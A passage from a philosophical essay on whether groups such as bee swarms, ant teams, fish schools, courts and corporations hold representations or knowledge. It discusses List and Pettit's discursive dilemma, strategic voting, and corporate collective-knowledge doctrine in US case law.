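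A sceptic like Ludwig could answer that the bees resemble the walkers who wear paths across a campus. Each scout inspects, dances and signals, and the colony's choice is just the combined result. But the walkers have nothing like the quorum. The piping depends on how many scouts are at a site, not on which ones, so replacing half of them with other scouts would leave the outcome the same. A full list of what each bee did would account for the flight, but different lists could lead to the same flight, and the number of scouts at the site explains what those lists have in common. That number is a good candidate for a group-level representation, though what it represents remains open.

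### Swarms and brains

The model resembles some theories of how brains make decisions, and the University of Bristol quotes Seeley's team on the similarities. In both cases, populations of neurons or bees build up noisy evidence for different alternatives and inhibit one another, and the first population to reach a threshold determines the choice. If neuroscientists are right that the activity of such a population of neurons represents the evidence, then the activity of bees playing the same role seems to represent it too. Anyone who disagrees would have to say what else the neurons have that makes their activity a representation, or accept that the neurons do not represent anything either.

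In *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism*, Reina, Bose and colleagues (2018) treat a simulated colony like a subject in a perception experiment. They tested whether it follows Weber's law, which holds that the smallest difference a subject can reliably detect is a fixed fraction of the size of what it is comparing. For example, a person who can just tell 10 kilograms from 11 should need about 22 kilograms to notice a difference from 20. The simulated colony followed this law when it compared nest sites. It also decided faster when the sites were better and more slowly when there were more of them, as people do in similar tasks.

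These are predictions from a model, and an earlier study of real rock ants looking for a nest did not find Weber's law. Even if bees follow it, the law is weak evidence of representation, because slime moulds follow it too. The slime mould result is consistent with *Collective intelligence* (2024), a review covering systems from cells to swarms, which treats cognitive abilities as lying on a spectrum and recommends studying such systems with the tools of behavioural science. Following that advice does not require deciding whether the systems have inner states that stand for anything.

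A scout bee also differs from a neuron in having a good claim to representations of her own, since she has inspected a cavity, judged it and remembered where it is. *The 2025 motile active matter roadmap* notes that group behaviour evolved after individual cognition, so each animal often already has the abilities that its group needs. A swarm's success could therefore depend more on the abilities of its members than a brain's success depends on those of its cells. Measuring how much more would require giving individuals and groups the same problem.

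### Ants and people in the same maze

In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) gave ants and people a version of the "piano-movers" puzzle, because both are good at moving large loads, alone or together. The solver had to get a T-shaped object through two narrow doorways, which is possible only with an indirect series of turns. The obvious first move, pushing the long end of the T through the first doorway, fails.

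The team built the maze in several sizes with the same proportions. Longhorn crazy ants, about 2.5 millimetres long, worked alone, in groups of about 7 or in groups of about 80. People worked alone, in groups of 6 to 9 or in groups of 26 (Felton, in *Watch Ants Outsmart Humans In The Piano Movers Puzzle*). The ants' load smelled of food and their nest lay beyond the second doorway, which gave them a reason to pull.

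Some of the human groups could talk freely. The others wore masks and eyeglasses and could not speak or gesture, so they could communicate only by pulling on the load's handles, which had force sensors. This put them in much the same position as the ants, whose chemical signals are practically useless in this puzzle.

Larger groups of ants did better. According to Giancotti's summary of the published results in *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*, very few single ants solved the puzzle, small groups solved it about half the time, and large groups always solved it eventually. He estimates from the charts that about 60% of individual people succeeded within 13 attempts, compared with roughly 17% of groups that could not talk and 75% of groups that could. By contrast, the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* reports that groups that could talk only matched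 their average member. People still did better than ants overall, though the best ant groups beat the slowest human groups.

Without speech, people chose the most obvious move, apparently because they expected everyone else to do the same. The sensors show that a few people pulled first, the load moved in the direction of their combined pull, and the rest quickly followed. Dreyer and colleagues liken this to a majority vote among the first pullers. The combined pull is a state of the group that guides what the group does next. Since these groups had such a state and still performed worse than single people, poor performance doesn't prove that a group lacks one.

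### Memory or momentum

Ants tend to follow the load's motion too, but this helps them. In the researchers' simulation, an ant that has just taken hold pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds, then mostly pulls in whichever direction the load is already moving. With only a few ants, the load wanders and gets stuck. When many ants carry it, no single ant has much effect, so the load keeps its course and slides along any wall it meets until it reaches an opening. The simulated ants have no information about the shape of the maze, yet they perform much like real ones.

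Dreyer and colleagues conclude that large groups of ants store a short-term memory in their "internally ordered state", the alignment of their pulling. No ant needs to remember the direction, because each follower can sense it from the load where she grips it.

A group that keeps moving in one direction doesn't necessarily remember anything, since a rolling ball also keeps its direction without remembering the push. But unlike the ball, such a small load would stop almost at once if the ants let go. It keeps moving because of how the ants respond to its motion, and they also respond to new information. Gelblum, Pinkoviezky and colleagues (2015), in *Ant groups optimally amplify the effect of transiently informed individuals*, found that the ants' rules keep the group close to the boundary between wandering at random and moving in a straight line, where one informed ant can steer it most effectively.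 In *Maximal response to a mechanical leader at critical group size in ant collectives* (2025), researchers steered the group with a mechanical leader, and the ants responded most strongly at one particular group size.

The shared direction therefore passes the test of information, because it depends on earlier pulls, many of them towards the nest. It passes the test of use, because the followers act on it. It also does well on the test of level, because it lasts longer than the ten seconds or so that any one ant stays informed.

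It is hard to say how this direction could be wrong, though. Suppose it stands for the direction in which the load was moving a moment ago. If someone turned the load by hand and the ants carried on in the new direction, the group would have lost its old course but would not hold a false record of it, because its only record is the course it is now following. If the direction instead stands for where the nest is, it could certainly be wrong. But sliding along walls in other directions helps the group solve the puzzle, so a group that solves it well would often misrepresent where the nest is.

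Dead ends are also a problem for the second reading. Ofer Feinerman, who leads the group behind these studies, explains in CORDIS's *Collective cognition in ants augmented by individual consciousness* that collective motion gets a load around rocks but would leave it stuck in a cul-de-sac. Individual ants that know the way have to free it. If the group had a representation of the nest's direction that it could check against anything, it would probably need less rescuing. "Persistence" seems a safer word than "memory" for what the experiments have found so far, and it is at best contested whether the case passes the test of possible error.

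Homing pigeons are a useful contrast. *Collective route memories emerge through differential forgetting of navigational information in homing pigeons* (2026) uses "collective memory" to describe how larger groups better retain learned solutions. A flock can get a learned route wrong, because the route it flies today can be compared with an earlier one. The difficulty is deciding whether the memory belongs to the flock or to its members, since each pigeon may remember part of the route.

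### Two species of fish in the same tank

The ants' improvement in larger groups is impressive because single ants nearly always fail. A group's success is much weaker evidence of a group-level state when its members can do the task alone. *Collective gradient sensing in fish schools* (Puckett, Pokhrel and Giannini, 2018) compares two fish species that solve the same problem, one as a group and the other as individuals.

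They projected a moving dark spot, blurred by flickering noise, onto the floor of a shallow tank, and filmed schools of 16, 32, 64 and 128 fish for five minutes at a time. Both species, golden shiners and rummy-nose tetras, prefer the dark. The researchers scored each school by how dark its surroundings were on average, corrected for how well it would have done had the light not changed. Tetras did better than shiners, most clearly in the smaller schools. (The largest schools could not all fit inside the spot, and shiners are bigger fish that swim further apart.)

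To find out why, the team checked whether each fish accelerated towards its neighbours or towards darker water. Shiners mostly followed their neighbours and showed no clear sign of detecting the direction in which the light was fading. Tetras followed the light gradient, so the more successful school was the one whose members could sense the gradient themselves. An observer who took better results as a sign of a group-level representation would have wrongly credited the tetras with one, rather than the shiners.

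A shiner swims fast in bright water and slowly in dark water, and turns towards its neighbours. Hein, Rosenthal and colleagues (2015) simulated fish with similar rules in *The evolution of distributed sensing and collective computation in animal populations*. When a favourable patch moves away, the fish left at its edge speed up, turn towards the slower fish still inside, and so follow the patch. Simulated populations that evolved these rules also divided themselves among several patches in proportion to the patches' sizes, although no individual could assess those sizes.

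In such a school, the differences in speed from one side to the other carry information about the gradient that no single fish has, and the school's movement depends on them. Presumably these differences could also mislead the school. If an experimenter slowed down a few fish in bright water, their neighbours might gather there as though it were dark. That experiment would give better evidence of whether the school represents the gradient than any measure of how well it finds the dark.

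Honeybees fall between the tetras and the shiners. Each scout judges the quality of a cavity for herself, much as a tetra senses the light, so the scouts' individual judgments are enough to explain why a swarm prefers roomy nest boxes. But a swarm can also pick the best of five boxes when hardly any scout has seen more than one, which is closer to what the shiners do.

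## A court that votes on connected questions

A swarm of bees looking for a home only has to decide where to live, so its answer can't contradict its other decisions. A court or committee usually has several questions to decide, and its answer to one limits what it can sensibly answer to the others. Such a group can end up holding a view that most or even all of its members reject. It would then be hard to maintain that the group's view is just its members' view, and List and Pettit base much of their argument for group agents on this possibility.

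### Three judges and a contract

Suppose three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under legal doctrine, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct would breach such a contract. The judges disagree as follows.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
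| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Judge 3 thinks that the defendant did what such a contract would have forbidden, but that no valid contract existed. Although each judge's own answers are consistent, the majority's answers are inconsistent because two judges find a contract and two find a breach, but only one finds the defendant liable.

The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager discussed a case of this kind in 1993, and the problem became known in jurisprudence as the doctrinal paradox. The verdict depends on what the judges vote on. Under conclusion-based voting, they vote only on liability, and the defendant wins by two votes to one. Under premise-based voting, they vote separately on the contract and the breach, then derive the verdict from the two results, and the defendant loses.

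The pattern need not be a freak. If each judge were equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of views on contract and breach, independently of the other two, a court of three would run into it in 6 cases out of 64, or about 9% of the time. (Real judges hear the same evidence, so the actual rate could be quite different.)

### List and Pettit's theorem

*Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) showed that the problem extends well beyond courts and called the general version the discursive dilemma. In one of its examples, the employees who own a company are considering giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Three employees agree that this makes sense only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each condition,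 so premise-based voting would commit the company to the sacrifice anyway.

The dilemma can also build up over months. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. If a majority then votes in September against cutting other spending, that decision may conflict with the two earlier ones.

List and Pettit proved a theorem that covers majority voting and many other rules. They consider any rule that takes each member's yes-or-no judgments on a set of claims and returns a set of judgments for the group. The group has at least two members, and the claims include two independent ones, P and Q, as well as "P and Q" and its negation.

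List and Pettit want the group's judgments to be as orderly as a rational person's. The judgments should be complete, so that the group accepts either each claim or its negation, and consistent, so that it never accepts both. They should also be deductively closed, meaning that the group accepts whatever follows from what it already accepts. For instance, a court that accepts that there was a contract and that it was breached must also accept that the defendant is liable. List and Pettit assume that every member's own judgments meet these standards.

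They then place three conditions on the rule. Universal domain requires it to work for every combination of rational judgments the members might hold. Anonymity requires the result to stay the same if two members swap judgments. Systematicity requires the group's answer to each question to depend only on the members' votes on that question, and in the same way for every question. The theorem is that no rule can meet all three conditions and always give the group complete, consistent and deductively closed judgments.

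The three judges are enough to show how the proof works. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of votes for a claim can matter. "There was a contract" and "there was a breach" each have two votes, but so does "there was not both a contract and a breach", from judges 2 and 3. The court must therefore accept all three claims or none of them. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept that there was both a contract and a breach. That implies there was a contract, which the court did not accept. The argument holds however many votes a claim needs to pass, so requiring two-thirds, or even letting the minority win, would not help.

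Real groups avoid the theorem's result by giving something up. Discussion may bring members' views closer together, so that the problematic combinations don't arise. Majority voting is consistent for an odd number of people if they can be lined up so that, on every claim, those who accept it are all to one side of those who reject it. The group then takes the view of the person in the middle. The three judges can't be lined up this way. A company can instead give up anonymity and let its directors decide. A group could also require special majorities. With three questions, a majority of more than two-thirds on each guarantees consistency, but in a court of three that means unanimity, and these judges don't all agree on any of the questions.

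List and Pettit also consider letting the group contradict itself or ignore what follows from its judgments. They doubt that such judgments could guide action. If they are right, a group that did either would have trouble passing the test of use.

### What the court thinks and what the judges think

Premise-based voting gives up systematicity. The judges decide by majority whether there was a contract and whether it was breached, and the court derives its verdict on liability from those two results, whatever the judges think about liability itself. The court holds the defendant liable although two of its three judges disagree. For this to work, the members have to agree on which questions are the premises, and List and Pettit accept that they often won't. Someone who felt sure that the defendant was not liable could reason backwards and conclude that one of the premises must be false.

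List and Pettit still hold that a group's attitudes supervene on its members' contributions, which means that, under a given procedure, the group's attitudes can't differ unless those contributions do. According to *Group agency and supervenience* (2006), this dependence must in general be "setwise" rather than "proposition-wise" if the group is to be rational. The court's judgment on liability would then depend on what the judges think about all the questions in the case, not only on what they think about liability.

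Suppose judge 3 now agrees with judge 2 that there was a contract but no breach. Judge 3 still thinks the defendant is not liable, so the judges' opinions on liability remain one for and two against. But only judge 1 now finds a breach, so the court now finds the defendant not liable. Knowing each judge's opinion on liability is therefore not enough to work out the court's, but knowing all the judges' answers and the voting rule is.

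*How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that the core of List and Pettit's argument is invalid. List and Pettit start from the premise that a group's belief about one thing often depends on its members' attitudes to other things, and conclude that facts about groups can't readily be reduced to facts about individuals or predicted from them. The example of the three judges shows why this step is doubtful, because their attitudes to the contract and the breach are still the attitudes of individuals.

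But the test of level requires less than that. The boiler's average passed when compared with the individual thermostats, even though anyone could calculate it from their readings. The court's findings have a similar role, and they also do fairly well on the other tests. They carry information about the contract as long as the judges respond to the evidence, and they can be wrong. The court also uses them, because a different finding on the breach would produce a different verdict.

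The court is a better example than the caretaker with the ten dials, because the caretaker's own belief explained why the boiler was lit. A clerk who counts the judges' votes learns that the court has found the defendant liable, but need not believe that the defendant is liable. In the employee-owned company, nobody believes that the sacrifice is justified, so the decision to make it can't be one member's belief that the others went along with.

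A sceptic like Ludwig could answer that officials enforce a verdict because of their own beliefs about what the court decided. That is true, but those beliefs are about the verdict, which is itself about the defendant. A better objection is that a verdict gets its meaning from people, as the pencil lines on the ship's chart do. This again counts mainly against the existence of a group-level thinker.

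### Judges who care about the verdict

The theorem alone doesn't show that there are group agents. Moen's *Collective agency and positive political theory* (2024) observes that political scientists who explain politics through individual choices usually take such results to show that groups are not rational decision-makers. List and Pettit's *Group agency* (2011) instead concludes that there really are agents over and above the individuals who compose them. It compares a group's members to a person's neurons, since in both cases studying the parts is a poor way to explain what the whole is doing.

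In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen (2023) accepts the theorem but rejects the group mind. His main objection is that, unlike neurons, group members have strategies. He relies on a principle of parsimony that List and Pettit also accept: we should attribute no more mentality to a system than we need to explain its behaviour. If the members' own beliefs and aims explain what a group does, there is no need to attribute agency to the group as well.

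Suppose judge 2 cares more about the verdict than about the reasons for it. Judge 2 sees that an honest vote that the contract was valid would help make the defendant liable, and votes that it was invalid to avoid this. Only judge 1 now votes that the contract was valid, so the court finds that it was not, and the claim against the defendant fails. Moen calls judge 2's preferences outcome-oriented. A judge with reason-oriented preferences, who cares most that the court accepts a particular premise, has no motive to misreport their view under premise-based voting.

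Changing the voting rule will not remove the temptation. As Moen points out, List himself proved with Franz Dietrich in 2007 that when questions are connected and a few modest conditions hold, the only rule nobody can manipulate is one that lets a single person decide everything. Whoever chooses the questions also has power. A presiding judge who wanted the defendant to win would put only liability to the vote. Legal doctrine presumably makes this harder in a contract case than it is when setting the agenda for a party meeting.

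Moen argues that the members' motives, not the procedure, determine the result. If judges 2 and 3 both care most about the outcome, they will defeat liability under either procedure, by voting against it or by denying a premise. If both care most about a premise, the defendant will lose under either procedure. Under conclusion-based voting, they would vote for liability because the court can't find the defendant liable without accepting the premise they care about.

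This works only because the two judges share the same motive. Suppose judge 2 cares about the outcome, while judge 3 wants the court to recognise the breach. Under premise-based voting, judge 2 denies the contract and the defendant wins. Under conclusion-based voting, judge 3 joins judge 1 in voting for liability and the defendant loses. The judges' opinions and motives are the same in both cases, so only the procedure can explain the difference. Moen could reply that the procedure is part of what each judge responds to. That seems reasonable, but it is a weaker claim than that motives, rather than procedures, determine the outcome.

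### Groups with false beliefs

An earlier paper, Moen, in *Redundant Group Agency*, describes what misreporting can do to a group's picture of the world. Three members of a political party vote on whether greenhouse-gas emissions cause global warming, on whether the party should support policies to reduce emissions if they do, and on whether it should support such policies. All three accept that emissions cause warming. But two of them oppose the policies, and they deny the science to make sure of defeating them. The party therefore officially rejects a fact that all its members accept. (Honest votes would have defeated the policies anyway, but the two could not be certain how the others would vote.)

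An observer who took the intentional stance towards this party would wrongly expect it to accept overwhelming evidence, as a rational agent would. The vote is easy to explain by looking at the individual members and their motives. Moen concludes that treating groups as agents is reliable only in ideal conditions, when members report what they really believe.

List and Pettit respond to strategic voting by looking for procedures under which voting honestly is each member's best option. Where no such procedure is available, they propose changing what the members care about, which might happen in a society that esteems people for thinking as members of a group. They admit it is hard to see how to bring this about. Moen objects that List and Pettit set out to give an account that would work for real people, who vote strategically when it suits them.

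People also deny facts that don't suit them. Moen imagines Linda, who rejects the evidence about global warming because she wants to keep consuming as much as she does. He argues that her case is different because there are no smaller agents inside her, each with a strategy of its own. Rovane (2014) might not accept this contrast, since she holds that rational unity is always a product of effort and will, and that it can arise in a group, in a whole human life or in only part of a human being. On her view, Linda's unity isn't guaranteed either, but that isn't enough to show that her parts bargain with one another as judges do.

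Moen accepts talk of group agents as a useful fiction. He borrows three kinds of fiction from Pettit, who rejects them all as accounts of what group agents are. Such talk may be a figure of speech for what the members think, it may give more authority to the decisions of a ruler or committee that acts in everyone's name, or it may simplify a theory that predicts what groups will do.

### Does misreporting remove the representation?

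A finding can be false only if it stands for something. If the court finds that there was no contract when there was one, it has made the kind of mistake that the test of possible error requires. To conclude from false findings that there is no group agent, Moen also needs Dennett's criterion, under which a system is not an agent if we can't usefully predict it as one. List and Pettit accept this criterion, so the objection is serious for them, but realists about representation can reject it.

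Judge 2 denies the contract only because the court's finding controls the verdict, so the misreporting is even evidence that the court uses the finding. The evidence and the judges' real opinions stay the same, but one finding changes and the verdict changes with it. This resembles Harding's intervention on a language model.

When judges choose their premises to fit the verdict they want, the main harm is to information, because the court's finding on the contract starts to reflect their sympathies instead of the evidence. Occasional misreporting makes the court's representation of the contract unreliable. If all the judges misreported in every case, the finding might no longer vary with whether there was a contract, in which case it would fail the test of information and the court would have no representation of the contract at all. Moen's argument shows that such a court is possible. Showing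 that real courts are like this would require evidence of how often judges misreport, which neither the theorem nor his examples provide.

Parsimony remains a problem on the test of level. Judge 2's strategy explains why the court denied a contract that two of its judges believed in, and no account of the court as a single thinker could explain this as well. But the strategy explains how the finding arose, not what it does afterwards. If other officials later have to act on the finding, they will act on what the court found, and judge 2's reasons will make no difference unless somebody discovers them. We could describe those officials' actions entirely in terms of individual beliefs, but many of those beliefs would be about the court's finding, so the description would still refer to it.

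### Parties who speak for themselves

Pettit has another answer to how we can tell that a group is an agent. He thinks we do so by dealing with it as a party that speaks for itself. When a company signs a contract with a supplier, it states what it accepts and what it will do, and the supplier can hold it to this. The supplier doesn't have to study the company's behaviour for months, as a biologist might study a swarm.

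A group needs some organisation before it can be such a party. Pettit (2023) distinguishes five elements of group agency, which are flexibility in pursuing purposes, the acquiescence of individuals, authorising a voice, constructing that voice, and a capacity for commitment. The discursive dilemma shows why members might have to construct a voice and not just appoint a spokesperson. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that the majority could speak for the whole group, but Pettit objects that the majority can contradict itself. Nobody could rely on a court that announced that there was a contract, that the defendant had breached it and was not liable. Premise-based voting is one way of giving the court a voice, so that others can hold the court to what it says.

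It is less clear how a group first acquires a voice. In *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, Townsend (2013) finds a bootstrapping puzzle in Pettit's theory that individuals become a group agent by undertaking to reason collectively. Undertaking something seems to be an action, so the group would apparently have to be an agent already. The three judges avoid the puzzle because their court and its procedures existed before they joined it. A new club has no existing procedures, but its founders could each separately agree to follow one, and the club's own undertakings could begin once that procedure was in place.

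Pettit's approach partly answers Moen's example of the political party. Once the party has officially denied that emissions cause warming, its opponents will quote the denial and its candidates will have to defend it. The official position might also predict the party's next manifesto better than the members' private opinions would. This applies only if the party treats its position as binding. If it publishes a statement and then ignores it, the statement represents nothing on which the party acts. And a swarm of bees never makes statements, so a search for groups that speak for themselves would miss it even if it did represent where it ought to live.

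## A company and what it knows

A company can state its position in a contract, but court disputes are often about what it knew and never stated. Many offences require a guilty state of mind. American courts usually find one by attributing to the company whatever an employee knew while doing its work, under a rule called respondeat superior ("let the master answer"). *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, a law review article, traces the rule's use in criminal cases to a 1909 Supreme Court decision about a railway. The company is then like the building with the caretaker, because one person has the belief and the company gets the credit or blame.

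The rule doesn't help when no single employee knows enough. The law firm Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026) gives the example of a company that makes a false statement to the government when two employees each know only part of the truth. Neither employee lied, so the company may not be criminally liable. Some courts have closed this gap with the collective knowledge doctrine, which adds up what the employees know, but according to Covington the doctrine appears only sporadically in the case law.

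### Thirty-one cash withdrawals

The best example of the doctrine is *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, a federal appeals court. Between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer, James McDonough, made 31 cash withdrawals of more than $10,000 from one branch. Each time he gave a single teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received all the money at once. Federal regulations required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000 within 15 days. The bank reported none of these until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

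The bank was guilty only if it had wilfully failed to report, so it had to know about the requirement. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. If employee A knew one facet of the requirement, B a second and C a third, then "the bank knows them all". The bank objected that a jury could convict it on this basis merely for having poor internal communications. The First Circuit upheld the instruction and all 31 convictions. It reasoned that corporations divide knowledge and duties into small components, which together make up what the corporation knows about an operation.

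The decision is narrower than this suggests. The judge let the jury add up what different employees knew, but she did not let it add up innocent acts to find wilfulness. For that, the jury had to find either that an employee had wilfully failed to file a report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference". The government also had good evidence about individuals. A former teller testified that she knew the withdrawals were reportable, and that a head teller knew it too but once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". A May 1983 memo had told all head tellers and branch managers to report multiple transactions totalling more than $10,000 in a day. So the jury could have convicted the bank without combining what different employees knew.

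### A pool of innocent knowledge

Combining what different employees knew mattered more in the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010). The company, known as SAIC, advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on rules for recycling radioactive material and had promised to avoid conflicts of interest. It also worked for two companies involved in a project that would recycle such material. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which penalises anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. A jury found that SAIC had knowingly submitted 60 false claims and made 17 false statements, and the judgment came to about $6.5 million.

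The trial judge had told the jurors to treat the knowledge of all the employees as "one collective pool of information". If the pool gave a reasonably complete picture of the false claims, they could find that SAIC had acted knowingly. The D.C. Circuit held that the instruction was wrong and ordered a new trial on the False Claims Act counts. It allowed the jury to find that SAIC knew its claims were false even if no individual was aware of both the contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts.

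The court gave two reasons for not following *Bank of New England*. First, the guilty intent in that case had still depended on particular employees, whereas here the pooled knowledge was a substitute for anyone's guilty state of mind. Second, the First Circuit had wanted to stop corporations from escaping liability by dividing up what they know, but the False Claims Act already addresses that problem by covering "deliberate ignorance" and "reckless disregard" as well as actual knowledge. If a contractor's structure kept it from learning that its claims were false, the government can try to prove deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard instead.

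Some SAIC employees apparently knew about both the promise and the other work, and a properly instructed jury might have reached the same verdict. The D.C. Circuit did not find that SAIC lacked knowledge, and it did not overrule *Bank of New England*, which came from a different court and concerned a different statute. Courts still disagree about how to establish a company's guilty knowledge or intent, which lawyers call scienter. Erickson (2024) divides their approaches into respondeat superior, collective scienter and a rule that focuses on high-ranking managers.

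### Two facts that never meet

Suppose an engineer at a manufacturer knows that a certain valve fails above 80 °C, and a salesperson knows that a customer's plant runs at 90 °C. The two never talk. A manager who knows neither fact signs a letter telling the customer that the valve is suitable, and the company ships the valve. Under the jury instruction in *Bank of New England*, the company knew that the valve would fail.

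The two employees' beliefs pass the test of information, since together they are enough to work out whether the valve will fail in that plant. But they fail the test of use. If the engineer had believed that the valve was safe up to 100 °C, the two beliefs together would have implied that it was suitable, and the manager would have signed the same letter. The engineer and the salesperson could each be wrong about a temperature, but no state of the company stands for this valve failing in this plant, so the company has no state that could be wrong about that. The combination also fails the test of level, because it explains nothing that the company does, even though no single employee has it.

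The company may even represent the opposite of what it knows under the instruction. If the warehouse ships the valve because the letter describes it as suitable, the letter is a state that guides the company's behaviour. The company has made a mistake, and it would be odd to call the mistake knowledge.

Suppose the company has a database that compares each valve's limit with the temperature at the customer's plant and blocks the order if the plant is too hot. Changing either number can change what gets shipped. If somebody enters the plant's temperature as 60 instead of 90, the database will approve a dangerous order, which is a clear case of error. No employee has to believe anything about this valve in this plant. The approval therefore plausibly passes all four tests, although one could still say, as with the boiler's controller, that the representation belongs to the database and not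 to the company. If a safety officer instead compares the numbers and stops the order by hand, the officer's belief is enough to explain why the order was stopped.

The collective knowledge instruction treats all these companies alike, so it describes poorly what happens inside them. It makes more sense as a rule about responsibility. A company that gains from dividing up its work should perhaps also be responsible for combining the results, and an earlier decision quoted in *Bank of New England* holds a corporation responsible for its employees' "failure to act accordingly". The D.C. Circuit's approach is closer to the four tests. It lets a court penalise a company for recklessly failing to find something out, without having to say that the company knew it.

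Some legal scholars would make the doctrine depend more on how a company works. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* argues that a collective knowledge instruction is appropriate when a corporation's internal regulatory systems have become too weak to handle the complexity that the law requires. Diamantis, in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, treats effort and obviousness as relevant. So it would presumably matter how hard it was to bring the two temperatures together and how obvious the danger would have been to anyone who did.

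### Records that nobody has read

Software can greatly reduce the effort. Suppose the engineer's test report and the salesperson's emails are both on the company's servers, along with an AI system that can search them and answer questions. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, argues that what a corporation knows should depend on how quickly and reliably its people and machines can establish a fact. Each procedure for establishing it gets a score,

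s = (1 − ε) / (1 + T/τ)

Here T is the time or other resources the procedure is expected to take, τ is a reference value that depends on the context, and ε is the overall chance of error. An AI system can retrieve the wrong document, misstate what is in it, or approve a wrong answer when checking it. If these errors are independent, 1 − ε is the product of the chances of avoiding each one. The company's score for a fact is the score of its best available procedure. The company counts as knowing the fact if this score reaches a threshold, which varies with the stakes and the legal standard.

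For example, let τ be one hour. If employees need nine hours to find the two temperatures and are wrong 2% of the time, the score is 0.98/10, or about 0.1. Suppose an AI system needs six minutes, with error rates of 5%, 10% and 2% at the three stages. It gets all three right about 84% of the time, so it scores 0.84/1.1, or about 0.76. With a threshold of 0.7, the company knows that the valve will fail once the system is installed, even if nobody ever asks.

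The formula also lets speed make up for unreliability. A procedure that takes an hour and is always right scores 0.5, the same as one that answers instantly and is wrong half the time. A court that adopted the measure would probably also want to require a minimum reliability.

Perrier applies the measure to several legal standards, including actual knowledge, constructive knowledge (roughly, what a company ought to have known) and wilful blindness. It works better for the last two. A board that could have found a fact in milliseconds has a much weaker excuse for ignorance than one whose archivists would have needed months. But being able to find a fact is different from representing it. As long as nobody runs the search, someone could change the temperature in the engineer's report without changing anything the company does.

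People also know many facts they aren't thinking about, such as their own phone numbers, but these normally come to mind when they matter. A company would resemble a person in this way if its software checked every order against its records, but not if it merely owned the software.

The difference may soon matter in court. *The Documentation Paradox* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) reports that much of a company's protection against liability depends on the records it can produce, and that the AI tools now spreading through ordinary work generate records of their own. A program that transcribes meetings might store an engineer's warning that no manager hears about. The transcript would carry information about the valve and could be inaccurate, but it would not guide any action until a person or another program used it. A lawyer could fairly use it to argue that the company should have known, but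 it would be much weaker evidence that the company did know.

### What good theories of firms are committed to

Economists ascribe beliefs to companies for a different reason, to help explain what the companies do. List's argument for group agents relies on this practice and on provisionally accepting whatever a good explanation requires. Suppose a firm cuts its prices shortly before a rival enters the market. An economist might explain the cut by saying that the firm expected the rival and wanted to protect its profits.

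Different managers, with different private opinions and ambitions, could have made the same price cut. The economist's theory describes what those cases have in common, which an explanation that mentioned only individuals would leave out.

Moen's strategic voters challenge this argument, since they suggest that a theory about individuals sometimes predicts better. The philosopher Robert Rupert raises a different objection in *Group Minds and Natural Kinds* (2019). Even if the economist's theory is excellent, he questions whether the states the theory describes are of the same kind as human mental states. The word "jade" names two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look similar but differ chemically. Someone who discovered how jadeite forms would not have learned how nephrite does. "Belief" could likewise name one kind of state in people and another in firms. Accepting the economist's theory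 would then commit us to the view that something in the firm affects its prices, but not to the view that it is the same kind of state psychologists study in people.

A defender of group minds can concede that corporate and human beliefs differ but say that both belong to a wider kind, much as bats and whales are both mammals. Rupert asks what evidence there is for the wider kind, and proposes a "tweak-and-extend" standard. Scientists often take a model that works well for one set of cases and find that, with small changes, it works for another. A model of human short-term memory might fit monkeys once researchers lower its capacity and speed up the forgetting. This would be evidence that the two sets of cases belong to the same kind. If researchers have to replace most of the model to make it fit, the evidence is weak, even if they still use the word "memory" for both.

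Rupert doubts that firms meet this standard. Models of human cognition describe in some detail how people perceive, remember and reason, while models of corporations describe departments, reports and lines of authority. He thinks the two have too little in common to establish a shared kind.

Economics textbooks describe a shopper as choosing the best available option given certain beliefs, and a firm as doing the same with profit in place of satisfaction. An economist might answer that this model carries over from people to firms with hardly any changes, but it leaves out how the choice is made, which is what Rupert wants to compare. Biologists can also describe a plant as allocating its resources for the greatest benefit, and few of them conclude that plants have beliefs.

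Under tweak-and-extend, a bee swarm may have a better claim than a company to belong to the same kind as human minds. The equations for a swarm choosing a nest closely resemble some models of how brains make decisions, and no model of a company in this dispute comes as close to a model of the brain.

### Would the same demand remove a person's beliefs?

Rupert's earlier objection, from 2005, is directly about group representations. Huebner, in *Distributing cognition* (2008), considers it the most troubling objection to collective mentality and discusses it at length. Rupert goes through the main theories of what makes a mental state stand for something and finds that none applies naturally to unions, courts or corporations. A corporation's likeliest representations are public documents, such as press releases. According to one theory, a state represents a condition if it has acquired the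 function of indicating it, as a state of the visual system might indicate an edge. But it is employees who detect a fall in sales, not the press release that reports it, and the release's words get their meaning from the people who write and read them.

Theories based on natural selection give the same result, since press releases, unlike organisms, don't pass on their differences to descendants. Other theories require a representation to share the structure of what it represents, but the arrangement of ink in a court's opinion doesn't mirror the legal ideas the opinion is about. Rupert also requires, much as the test of level does, that group representations cause something that individual representations don't already cause.

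A company's automated stock system may be a better place to look for representations than its documents. In many supermarkets, scanners at the tills lower a stored count each time somebody buys a carton of milk, and a low count triggers an order. The count indicates how much milk is left, and it can be wrong if someone steals a carton. Its meaning still depends on the designers who gave it this job, but it doesn't depend on any employee having a belief about the milk.

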